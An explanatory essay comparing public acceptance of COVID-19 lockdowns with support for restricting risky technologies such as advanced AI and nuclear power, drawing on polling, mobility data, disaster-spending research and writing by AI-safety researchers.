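# Public support for restricting risky technologies, compared with responses to pandemics

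## What is being compared?

Public support for restricting a technology is people's willingness to accept rules that ban it, slow it or set conditions on its use because of the harm it might do. Researchers and commentators often compare this support with the response to pandemics, especially COVID-19, because the two look so different. In the spring of 2020, most governments closed schools and told people to stay at home, and most people complied within weeks. Disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and experiments on dangerous viruses have lasted years or decades. The newest dispute is over artificial intelligence (AI), which some of its developers call a danger to humanity and most governments have restricted only lightly.

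Pandemic restrictions spread around the world within weeks in early 2020. According to an AFP count in Medical Xpress' *Coronavirus* (2020), 500 million people were under some form of confinement on 18 March, three billion a week later, and 4.5 billion, or 58 percent of humanity, on 17 April. About 2.93 billion of those 4.5 billion were under mandatory confinement, and the rest were under curfews, city quarantines or official advice. Phillips, Zhang and Petherick (2021), in *A year of living distantly*, used an Oxford database that scores the strictness of each country's closures from 0 to 100. At the start of March 2020, 90 percent of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90 percent scored between 45 and 95.

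An *acute response* is a measure against a harm that is already happening, such as a lockdown during an outbreak. A *precaution* is a measure against a harm that has not yet happened and may never happen. A *restriction* is any rule that stops, slows or sets conditions on an activity, from a safety standard to a ban. Acute responses and precautions can both be restrictions, but they can also take other forms, such as spending on hospitals. *Salience* is how much an issue influences people when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take in a poll.

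### Two differences at once

A lockdown and a limit on advanced AI differ in timing, since the virus was already killing people and the worst harms from AI are still to come. They also differ in whether people want the source of the harm, because many people want what AI can do for them and nobody wanted the virus. Crossing these two differences gives a grid with four cells.

| | Source nobody wants | Source people find useful |
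|---|---|---|
| **Harm under way** | Lockdowns in 2020 | Asbestos, leaded petrol |
| **Harm still to come** | Pandemic stockpiles before 2020 | Superintelligence |

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It does not exist yet, and the dispute over it is already loud. In September 2026, as a column in Mint's *Trump is in denial about AI’s danger* recounts, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton wanted regulators to clear AI products before release, as they do drugs. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in." (AI in general doesn't fit in one cell. Hinton's list of dangers also includes chatbots that push teenagers towards suicide, and that harm is not a forecast.)

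Lockdowns and restrictions on superintelligence are in opposite corners of the grid, so they differ in both the timing of the harm and the usefulness of its source. If people accept lockdowns but reject restrictions on superintelligence, they may be waiting for harm before they act, or they may be unwilling to give up something they like. We can't tell which from this comparison, but the other two cells can help. Stockpiles differ from lockdowns in timing, but the source of harm is still a pathogen. Leaded petrol differs from lockdowns in the usefulness of the source, while the harm is under way in both.

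The record on stockpiles is poor. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile, the US federal reserve of medicines and equipment, supplied 85 million N95 masks, the fitted kind that block most airborne particles. The government never replaced most of them, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the stockpile's budget had stayed roughly flat since 2002 while its duties grew, and that it fell overall between 2010 and 2017. The group of agencies that advises on what to buy did not meet from 2018 to 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile shipped 90 percent of its relevant supplies in two weeks of March 2020, including about 12 million N95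 masks.

Governments took little precaution against a pandemic, even though nobody wanted one and experts had forecast it in some detail. In August 2019, U.S. federal and state officials spent four days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, and found that the country could neither make nor import enough protective equipment. A month later, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in *A World at Risk* (2019) of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments increase their efforts during a threat and forget about them afterwards. Stockpiling should have been one of the easier precautions, because it costs money but doesn't require anyone to stay indoors. The federal government did pay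 for some other precautions, and in the years after the attacks of 2001 it spent much of the stockpile's money on preparing for anthrax, smallpox and nerve agents.

Asbestos and leaded petrol suggest that usefulness matters as well. Asbestos resists fire and insulates cheaply, but its fibres cause cancer. Lead stopped engines from knocking but poisoned people who breathed the exhaust. Both did harm from the start, yet many governments took decades to ban them. The comparison with a virus is loose, though, because these harms build up slowly in the body, while COVID-19 filled hospitals within days. This speed of harm is a third difference, which the grid leaves out.

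The lockdown cell also includes restrictions that were largely precautionary. Phillips and colleagues report that most countries had not recorded a single COVID-19 death when they tightened their rules in March 2020. As late as June, 72 countries had yet to see an outbreak of more than 50 reported cases a day. Those countries closed early largely as a precaution, because they could see the harm elsewhere. This suggests that governments can act before they are hit, but they may need to see the harm happening to someone first.

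Lockdowns also restricted things people valued, even though nobody wanted the virus itself. In 2020, people gave up work, school, weddings and visits to their parents. If usefulness alone made restrictions unacceptable, people would have rejected the lockdowns.

### How the comparison reached AI

AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) made an early version of the argument during the first months of the pandemic. "Takeoff" means the transition from today's AI to systems that transform the world. Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people in the field found the prospect of a slow takeoff reassuring because gradual change would give institutions a chance to learn from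 weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there was a problem.

Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all of these chances and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the epidemic grew in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. People did not agree on the danger either. Some were still calling the virus "overblown" in March 2020, and anyone who acted early risked looking hysterical. She expected the same with AI, because institutions had failed to take the cheap measure of preparing for a pandemic, a tangible and widely recognised risk, and the risk from AI is harder to picture. She doubted that a slow takeoff would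 be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

One of Krakovna's readers argued that the pandemic created problems without recent precedent, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, whereas the underlying causes of misbehaviour in AI would stay much the same as the systems grew stronger. Others replied that governments had failed at COVID-19 problems that were simple and well understood, and the first reader accepted this. The same reader argued more convincingly that the two months most institutions took to act was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a change that unfolds over years. The reader admitted, though, that without a moment of crisis there might be nothing to trigger quick decisions. A further objection was that the aim with AI is to stop dangerous systems from ever existing, so the fair comparison would be with what governments did to prevent pandemics,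 judged on what they knew beforehand. Krakovna answered that pandemics are also partly preventable, through less contact with wild animals and tighter laboratory safety.

Another reader thought Krakovna had the analogy backwards, arguing that the virus hit a world that had been paying no attention, as a *fast* takeoff would, while the effects of gradually improving AI would be as obvious as cars in the street. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola count against the claim that the world had no warning. Krakovna still accepted part of the objection and said she was not very confident in the analogy. She compared the scramble of 2020 to a takeoff lasting months, and the world's general readiness before 2020 to a slow one. In the terms used above, she was separating acute response from precaution. Her argument about AI rests almost entirely on precaution, so the empty mask warehouse is better evidence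 for it than anything that happened in March.

After the Omicron variant appeared at the end of 2021, Krakovna went back to the post, endorsed it and added examples. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain had imposed travel bans against Omicron after it was already spreading there. Health authorities had been slow to agree that masks mattered and that the virus was airborne. She also counted the pandemic itself as a warning about gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, because a laboratory origin was at least possible. She knew of no significant new effort to ban such research. More hopefully, she added that governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, so perhaps institutions get better with practice at handling warnings that resemble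 earlier ones.

Data from the pandemic's first year only partly support that hope. Phillips and colleagues found that most countries that locked down more than once waited for higher case counts each time. The Philippines issued its first stay-at-home order at 19 reported cases a day, its second at around 560 and its third at around 2,500. Testing grew over the same months, so better counting must explain some of that rise. Australia issued its orders at progressively lower counts, from about 330 cases a day to 60, then 19, then 5. Few countries followed Australia's pattern, and nearly all of those that did had already brought transmission close to zero.

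*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* (2022), a post on an online forum, treats the response to the pandemic as typical of how humanity handles a crisis and predicts that people will muddle through the arrival of advanced AI in the same way, with neither triumph nor total collapse. It predicts that governments won't be competent enough to ban human-level AI, that people will learn to live with the technology even if it kills millions, and that misinformation will overwhelm the subject as soon as it enters politics. Its most useful point is that COVID-19 was "essentially pure threat", whereas AI also brings benefits, so AI should be even harder to get rid of.

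That last step is plausible, but the pandemic can't establish it. The virus persisted because it spreads so easily, whatever anyone wanted, and AI would persist because people chose to keep it. A reader's objection goes deeper. The post tells people to plan for the middle outcome, and nobody knows what the middle outcome is. There might be a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, with most of the probability on mixed results, or there might be a 97 percent chance of extinction or worse, in which case the middle outcome *is* the disaster. One pandemic says very little about which of these worlds we live in. (The same year the researcher Katja Grace made a case for slowing AI down that drew on technologies societies had in fact held back.)

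The comparison between AI and Covid reached a mass audience in February 2026. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to remember February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper still seemed eccentric, and told them that AI was at the same stage. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, advised them to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day and save some money, so the comparison was not yet about restriction. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, replied that anyone could catch the virus at any time, while AI would affect some jobs long before others and leave time to adjust. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, called AI an opportunity and worried that comparing it to a pandemic frightens people and pushes legislators to restrict it. They added that the panicked measures of 2020 were badly calibrated even for a pandemic. The writer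 Michael Lind has also used the analogy to argue against restriction.

Thomas Friedman (2026), in *It's time to cry wolf over AI*, used it for the opposite purpose. The column, from September, opens with Trump's prediction in February 2020 that the virus would go away by April. Friedman then describes both COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as failures of imagination, because experts had prepared for such things in theory but few had really pictured them. Friedman wants Washington and Beijing to defend power grids and water systems together, then agree on limits that keep AI from causing catastrophes on its own. Until that happens, Friedman favours slowing AI down. Friedman argues that people tolerate a hands-off policy because there has been no AI catastrophe yet, and predicts that "the pitchforks will be out" when one comes.

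A lack of imagination probably doesn't explain the response to COVID-19. Officials spent four days in 2019 rehearsing a pandemic, including a shortage of masks, but they lacked the money and time to act on what they found. Krakovna's account of wasted warnings fits that record better. A week later Friedman stretched the metaphor further, writing of "digital, biological and diplomatic viruses", as Raw Story's *Trump’s ‘unrestrained ignorance’ is leaving Americans exposed to new 'viruses'* (2026) reports. Calling AI a virus is vivid, but it leaves out the fact that AI is hard to restrict because people want it.

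### Opinion, salience and policy

Much of this writing fails to distinguish between what people think, how much they care, and what governments do. The AFP count of 4.5 billion confined people measures what governments did, and is weak evidence about whether people consented, since most of them were under orders.

Research on disasters shows why the distinction matters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US election returns with government spending and found that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 of later damage. Voters may still care about prevention. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research from 2022, concludes that they are more interested in preparedness than legislators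 assume.

Both findings can be true. People may favour preparedness when asked but not care enough about it for it to affect their vote. They may also find relief easier to judge than prevention, because they can see relief arrive but can't easily tell whether a flood did little damage because the money was well spent or because the rain was light. In either case, a politician who looks only at election results will underspend on prevention even though most voters favour it. The same gap between opinion and voting can exist for AI. A poll can show that most people want AI slowed down without showing whether any of them would change their vote over it.

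## How far did people accept restrictions during COVID-19?

Almost everyone in Britain supported the first lockdown. On 24 March 2020, the day after Boris Johnson told people to stay at home, the pollster YouGov (2020) asked 2,788 adults about the new rules. The question listed the few things people could still do: buy necessities, exercise once a day, get or give medical care, and travel to work if they could not work from home. According to YouGov's *Two thirds of Britons say it’s going to be easy to follow*, 93 percent supported the rules, including 76 percent who supported them strongly. In April, King's College London's *Coronavirus in the UK* put support at 89 percent, and 81 percent wanted the police to have extra powers. Only 7 percent told the pollster BMG that the lockdown was too severe.

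Americans were nearly as willing, although each state made its own rules. At the start of April, 78 percent favoured requiring people to stay at home except for essential errands, according to AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Protesters soon gathered outside state capitols, but Beaumont and Fingerhut (2020) reported in *AP-NORC poll: Few Americans support easing virus protections* that support was still about 8 in 10 in the third week of April. Only 12 percent thought the limits in their area went too far, and 26 percent thought they did not go far enough.

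People can tell a pollster they support restrictions without following them, so data on where people went are a useful check. *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month* covers 116 countries and measures how much time people spent at workplaces, compared with the first weeks of 2020. In the median country, this fell by 10.5 percentage points in March and by 47 points in April. The share of countries with stay-at-home rules peaked at 70.7 percent on 15 April.

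*The association between mobility and crime in England and Wales* follows people's movements for longer. The table gives the average change from January 2020.

| Visits to | March 2020 to February 2021 | March 2021 to February 2022 | March to October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and leisure | −42.0% | −12.3% | −4.1% |
| Public transport stations | −41.2% | −26.8% | −19.2% |
| Workplaces | −39.2% | −27.5% | −22.6% |

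By the period in the last column, the lockdown rules had ended and people had almost fully returned to shops and restaurants. They had not fully returned to the office, but by then this was more because they had got used to working from home than because of the virus.

Location data don't show why people stayed away from a place. Someone who didn't go to a closed pub may have been obeying the rules, afraid of the virus, or unable to go because it was closed. Fear and advice clearly had some effect, because many people changed their behaviour before the law required it. In a survey of 2,108 British adults on 17 and 18 March, described in Imperial College London's *Report 10* (2020), 71 percent said they had already changed their behaviour in response to government guidance.

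### Why acceptance came so quickly

People were frightened of COVID-19, with reason. King's College London found that only 14 percent of people in Britain thought "too much fuss" was being made about the coronavirus, compared with 55 percent who had thought so about swine flu during the 2009 and 2010 pandemic. Swine flu killed fewer than 500 people in Britain, and COVID-19 passed that number within weeks. The public was largely unconcerned about swine flu but stayed at home during COVID-19, which suggests that visible deaths influenced people more than the word "pandemic" did.

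Whether people believed the measures would work seems to have mattered less. In the Imperial survey, 63 percent thought washing their hands would be very effective, but only 31 percent thought the same of avoiding going out, and 19 percent of avoiding school. Others may have thought these measures fairly effective. A week later, nearly everyone backed a lockdown that relied on people staying at home. Nine in ten also told YouGov they would follow government advice even if they disagreed with it.

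Governments watched each other when deciding on restrictions. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied when OECD members (mostly rich countries) adopted five kinds of measure, including school closures and limits on movement. Almost 80 percent of these countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March 2020, although their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed widely.

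To explain the timing, Sebhatu and colleagues estimated the chance that a country would adopt a measure on a given day if it had not already done so. Each earlier adoption by another country in the same region raised that chance by about 32 percent, while the country's own death rate was a poor predictor. Stronger democracies were slower to adopt measures, but they responded more to their neighbours' decisions. Each extra point on a 100-point index of democracy lowered the daily chance of adoption by about 6 percent.

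Governments seem to have copied one another's restrictions, though countries in the same region also faced the same approaching epidemic. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for reported cases and deaths, but testing was so patchy in March 2020 that those figures were a poor guide to the danger. A government that saw hospitals fill up across the border and closed its own schools may have been learning from its neighbour's outbreak rather than copying its policy. Either way, each government that acted made it easier for the next, because ministers could point to other countries that had already taken the same step.

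Most governments also had the legal powers they needed. Ministers imposed England's lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health act, and Parliament did not approve them until weeks later. American governors used long-standing emergency powers under state law. They could therefore act without first drafting new laws, winning a majority for them and defending them against lobbyists while the virus spread.

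Government payments made the restrictions easier to bear. Three days before the British lockdown, the government promised to pay 80 percent of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, up to £2,500 a month. In the same month, the United States Congress approved payments of $1,200 for most adults and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. It's hard to say how much these payments increased support for the restrictions, since no country ran the same lockdown with and without them. But they removed the most obvious reason to break the rules, the need to earn a living.

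The rules also came with an end date, or seemed to. YouGov's question about how easy the British rules would be to follow concerned "the next three weeks". Time limits do appear to make restrictions easier to accept. De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, describe a German experiment in which a longer lockdown reduced acceptance more than a stricter one did. People in Spain were likewise less willing to stay confined the longer the proposed confinement lasted. (A restriction on a technology usually has no end date, so it gets no help from this.)

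Trust in leaders also rose sharply. Johnson's approval rating reached a record 55 percent in the week of the lockdown, according to Opinium's *UK: Public opinion on coronavirus*. The Independent (2020) reported a YouGov poll in which 52 percent approved of the government and 26 percent disapproved, the best balance for any British government since YouGov began asking in 2003. After the December election, more people had disapproved than approved. Trust probably helped people accept the lockdown, but the lockdown was popular, so it must also have caused some of the approval.

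### How support faded

The best evidence on compliance over time comes from *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021). The study combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone data from 124. It also adjusted for how strict the rules were at each moment, because people go out more when a government lets them. The adjusted results show how far people's adherence to equally strict rules changed over time.

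People gradually followed the more demanding precautions less. Five to six months after the first compulsory measure, their avoidance of gatherings had fallen by 0.68 points on a five-point scale. It then recovered slightly as winter approached, to 0.54 points below the starting level. Data on visits to shops and leisure sites showed the same pattern. Mask wearing rose by almost a point, even after Petherick and colleagues adjusted for stricter mask rules. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, while not seeing friends gets harder every month. Distancing declined less in countries where people trusted one another more.

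Case counts alone don't explain the decline in compliance. In Hong Kong, surveys in *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* show that people distanced less in December 2020 than in March, although cases and deaths were rising. People may also tire of strict rules faster than mild ones. Italy sorted its regions into tiers of restriction from November 2020, and *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* links the stricter tiers to more fatigue.

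People can keep supporting a rule while following it less and less. When Britain entered another national lockdown in January 2021, after ten months of restrictions, YouGov's *Vast majority support the new measures* found 85 percent support, only 8 points lower than for the first lockdown. De Wit and colleagues surveyed 54,010 people in the Netherlands in 12 rounds up to May 2021. On average, respondents supported every measure throughout, though they were least keen on limiting visitors at home and giving up foreign travel. The Dutch sample was not typical of the country, as 65 percent were women and 57 percent were highly educated, so it is better evidence of how support changed than of how high it was.

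American support fell much faster. By early May 2020 it was down to 71 percent (NBC Boston, *Majority Disapprove of Coronavirus Protests*, 2020). By mid-June only half of Americans favoured stay-at-home orders (Associated Press, *AP-NORC poll: Support for restrictions, virus worries wane*, 2020). The share who were very or extremely worried about infection in their family had also fallen, from 43 percent in April to 32 percent. By 24 June, new cases were close to their April record.

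Much of the fall in support was partisan. Between late April and early May, Republican support for stay-at-home orders fell from 70 to 57 percent in AP-NORC's polls, while Democratic support fell from 91 to 84. By June, three in ten Republicans and roughly six in ten Democrats were in favour. Donald Trump had begun to press for reopening in April and held an indoor rally in June, but his example can't fully explain the decline, because Democratic support had also dropped sharply. Many states were already lifting their orders, and some people may have felt that the emergency was over because their governor had said so.

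By May 2021, Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply about whether people should stay at home. In a Gallup survey that month, which Gigafact's *Do 71% of Democrats think COVID-19 lockdowns should continue* cites, 71 percent of Democrats thought healthy people should stay at home as much as possible, compared with 13 percent of Republicans. Vaccines were available by then, and 56 percent of Americans thought people should live normally.

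The backlash also led to legal limits on emergency powers. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020. In March 2021, Ohio's legislature overrode a veto by the state's Republican governor to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Two months later, Pennsylvania voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless legislators extend it. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened the powers of health officials or governors.

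Some of these laws are defensible. A power that lets one official close schools for a year without a vote should probably have a limit, and legislators can still extend an emergency they think is justified. But the laws also make it harder to act quickly. Restrictions arrived within weeks in 2020 partly because officials already had the power to impose them, and in many states the next governor will have less power to act before the danger is obvious to everyone.

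### Was it a panic?

Critics of AI regulation see the lockdowns as a warning against acting on fear. The title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes the comparison, and the subheading adds that rushed regulation is bad regulation. Michael Lind published the column on 24 September, during a debate that flared up when a junior researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction (Prospect, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*).

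Lind argues that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with any threat from AI. He rejects a comprehensive new regime for AI. He also doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because most examples of successful self-regulation come from industries that could do the public little harm. His main argument is that "there is no 'one' AI". He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence, and thinks the law should address each use separately.

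Lind supports this by citing an unlikely agreement between Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden. Trump wrote that the existing criminal and civil courts could catch anything bad. Khan pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. But in the post that Lind quotes, Khan also wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcement, so she was arguing for using existing laws now without ruling out new ones.

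Existing law also works mostly after the fact, once there is a crime to prosecute or an injury to sue over. The prospect of a lawsuit does make companies more careful, but it works badly against a harm so large that the company could never pay for it, or that leaves nobody to sue. Sector rules suit a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they are poorly suited to the danger Lind mocks in the title, which is supposed to come from a system's general abilities rather than any one use of it.

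In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay for the Brownstone Institute, which campaigned against lockdowns, Roger Bate accepts that AI may be dangerous but doubts the institutions that would restrain it. Bate argues that during the pandemic, authorities chose the most drastic measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. Bate expects the same whenever officials believe that survival is at stake, and also argues that governments rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly.

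Later events count against the last claim. England dropped its remaining domestic restrictions in February 2022, and American legislators took powers away from health officials. Bate's complaint about mistakes is harder to dismiss, because a government that closed schools on expert advice has a strong motive not to find out that it was wrong.

Another sceptical essay, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the think tank CSIS, groups warnings about AI with failed prophecies of famine and overpopulation. As one example, it contrasts a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with COVID-19's death toll, which it puts at 7 million over three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. The forecast was too high, but the pundit was much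 closer than people who expected nothing, and those deaths happened despite lockdowns and vaccines.

People still disagree about whether the lockdowns were an overreaction. In June 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that restrictions had prevented about 3 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. In their model, the restrictions accounted for nearly all of the fall in transmission, although people were also staying at home voluntarily. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled studies that compared stricter places with laxer ones, and concluded that the spring 2020 lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent. Critics object that this result depends on a few studies and on which others the economists left out.

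The effect of restrictions also differed between countries. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach analysed the first wave in 40 countries in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2022). They found that restrictions worked better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. A single worldwide verdict on lockdowns would therefore be misleading even if researchers agreed on the method.

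The harm was large and lasted longer than the restrictions. By late April 2020, 22 million Americans had applied for unemployment benefits. Between 2020 and 2022, the average maths score of American nine-year-olds fell by 7 points, the first fall since the national test began in the 1970s. The virus would have disrupted work and school even without any orders, so the lockdowns did not cause all of this harm. Long school closures are still the hardest part of the response to defend, since children were at little risk from the virus.

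In November 2025, Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. It also found that introducing milder restrictions sooner might have shortened the lockdown or avoided it altogether. By the inquiry's account, then, delay caused the worst of the rush. Lind is right that rushed rules tend to be bad, which is a reason to write rules for AI early, while there's time to debate them.

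### Preparing before and afterwards

In the BMG poll, 52 percent said that Britain had not been ready for an outbreak of this kind, and 27 percent said that it had. Governments may neglect preparation partly because voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, as Healy and Malhotra found in the United States.

Healy and Malhotra collected data on federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods can't distort the result. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness produced no detectable gain, even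 when a project began and ended within one presidential term.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage fell in counties that had received more preparedness spending. A 1 percent increase in that spending cost about $6.7 million nationally and reduced later damage by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. That is about $7.37 saved per dollar within a single four-year term. Because flood defences last longer than one term, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later terms, reduced for interest and wear, for a total of about $15 per dollar.

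The 0.105 percent estimate has a wide margin of error, so the saving in one term could be under $2 or as much as $13. The saving is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project might be worth less. Even at the low end, prevention would be well worth its cost. The government was spending about $195 million a year on it, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

They found that voters rewarded relief spending only when it was paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Like prevention spending, relief that served everyone, such as clearing debris, won no votes. This complicates the usual lesson that voters care only about the present, because they may be rewarding direct payments more than they are punishing spending on prevention. Almost no prevention money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if it did.

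Governments' record on preparing for pandemics since COVID-19 is mixed, even though the experience should have convinced them to prepare. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement after three years of talks, but they left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organisation, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology used in the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines.

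Partisan anger about the pandemic explains some of those decisions, so they may reflect the United States more than human nature. But they followed a disease that killed more than a million Americans, and nobody stood to lose a useful product by preparing for the next pandemic. Pandemics lead people to make great sacrifices during the emergency, and for longer than many officials expected, but they do much less to increase support for precautions, even against a harm everybody has just lived through.

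## Have societies held back useful technologies before?

Governments do little to prevent pandemics, which nobody wants, and many people who worried about AI used to assume that governments would do even less about technologies that people like. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought regulation to slow research towards human-level AI would fail because "everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.) likes scientific research", which creates jobs and cures diseases. Byrnes also expected the attempt to backfire by convincing AI researchers that safety advocates were their enemies.

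Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quoted Byrnes's objection and replied that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. Grace's list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. For example, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Grace offers the list as guesses, and some items are weak. Grace admits, for instance, that two of them, nuclear and biological weapons, may not be useful.

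Grace also thinks the economic pull of a technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year and no one was trying to stop penicillin. If small obstacles can delay something that valuable for a decade, deliberate opposition should be able to do more.

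The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different objection, that it would be very hard to get rival countries to slow down together. Grace answers that people often end up doing the same thing without any agreement. For example, almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street. People may all see that an option is bad for them, or they may fear their neighbours' disapproval.

A simple game in the essay shows when rivals would need a treaty. Two players each have ten units of value and decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If building is safe, both players always build, which is an arms race. If there is a 50 percent chance of everything being destroyed whenever either or both build, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, while neither loses anything if both hold back. Each player then does best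 by doing whatever the other does. With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of destruction passes 45 percent, and above 90 percent a player should hold back even if the other builds.

Grace made up the payoffs, and the thresholds would be much lower if extinction counted as worse than losing ten units. But the game shows how much the players' beliefs matter. Two governments will race if they think a technology is fairly safe, but they don't need a treaty to stop them if both think it will probably kill them.

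### Nuclear power

People had several reasons to fear nuclear reactors. One accident could spread radiation over a wide area, the waste stays dangerous for a very long time, and the same technology can help a country build bombs. Coal kills far more people for the same amount of electricity, but gradually, through air pollution. Opposition began with people who lived near planned reactors. In the early 1960s, protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and in the 1970s local people fought one at Wyhl in south-west Germany. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes how such campaigns grew into national organisations, including the German Green Party.

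Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that American nuclear power was declining before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, although many accounts date the decline to that accident. About 40 percent of American utilities' reactor cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity use had been growing by 7 percent a year, but the oil shocks of the 1970s cut that to about 3 percent. By 1975 utilities had 35 percent more capacity than they needed at peak times, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20 percent. Interest rates then reached about 20 percent, which is ruinous for a project that takes years to earn anything. Utilities had also started building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

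Heninger gives regulation more of the blame. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so reactors don't have to be this expensive. But costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had an accident like Three Mile Island. The most likely explanation is that the rules made reactors more expensive just as utilities stopped needing new ones, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects.

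Public hostility doesn't explain the American case well either. In 1994, eight years after the much worse accident at Chernobyl, Gallup first asked Americans about nuclear energy, and 57 percent favoured using it. Yet no utility started building a new reactor between 1978 and 2013. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners then built at the Vogtle plant cost about $35 billion, roughly two and a half times the budget.

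In Italy, by contrast, an accident led directly to a ban. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. In a referendum the next year, 70 to 80 percent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but in 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan.

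Construction slowed in many other countries too. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that growth in the number of plants fell sharply after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. In the United States, fossil-fuel interests gave more to candidates for Congress after the accident, and recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Part of what looks like the effect of public fear may therefore have been the effect of donations from a competing industry.

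The same economists estimate that, as a result, 389 plants were never built and air pollution took 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. The American figure looks much too high because they assumed that construction would have continued at its earlier pace. American utilities had placed their last order in 1978, so growth would have stopped anyway once they had finished the plants already under way.

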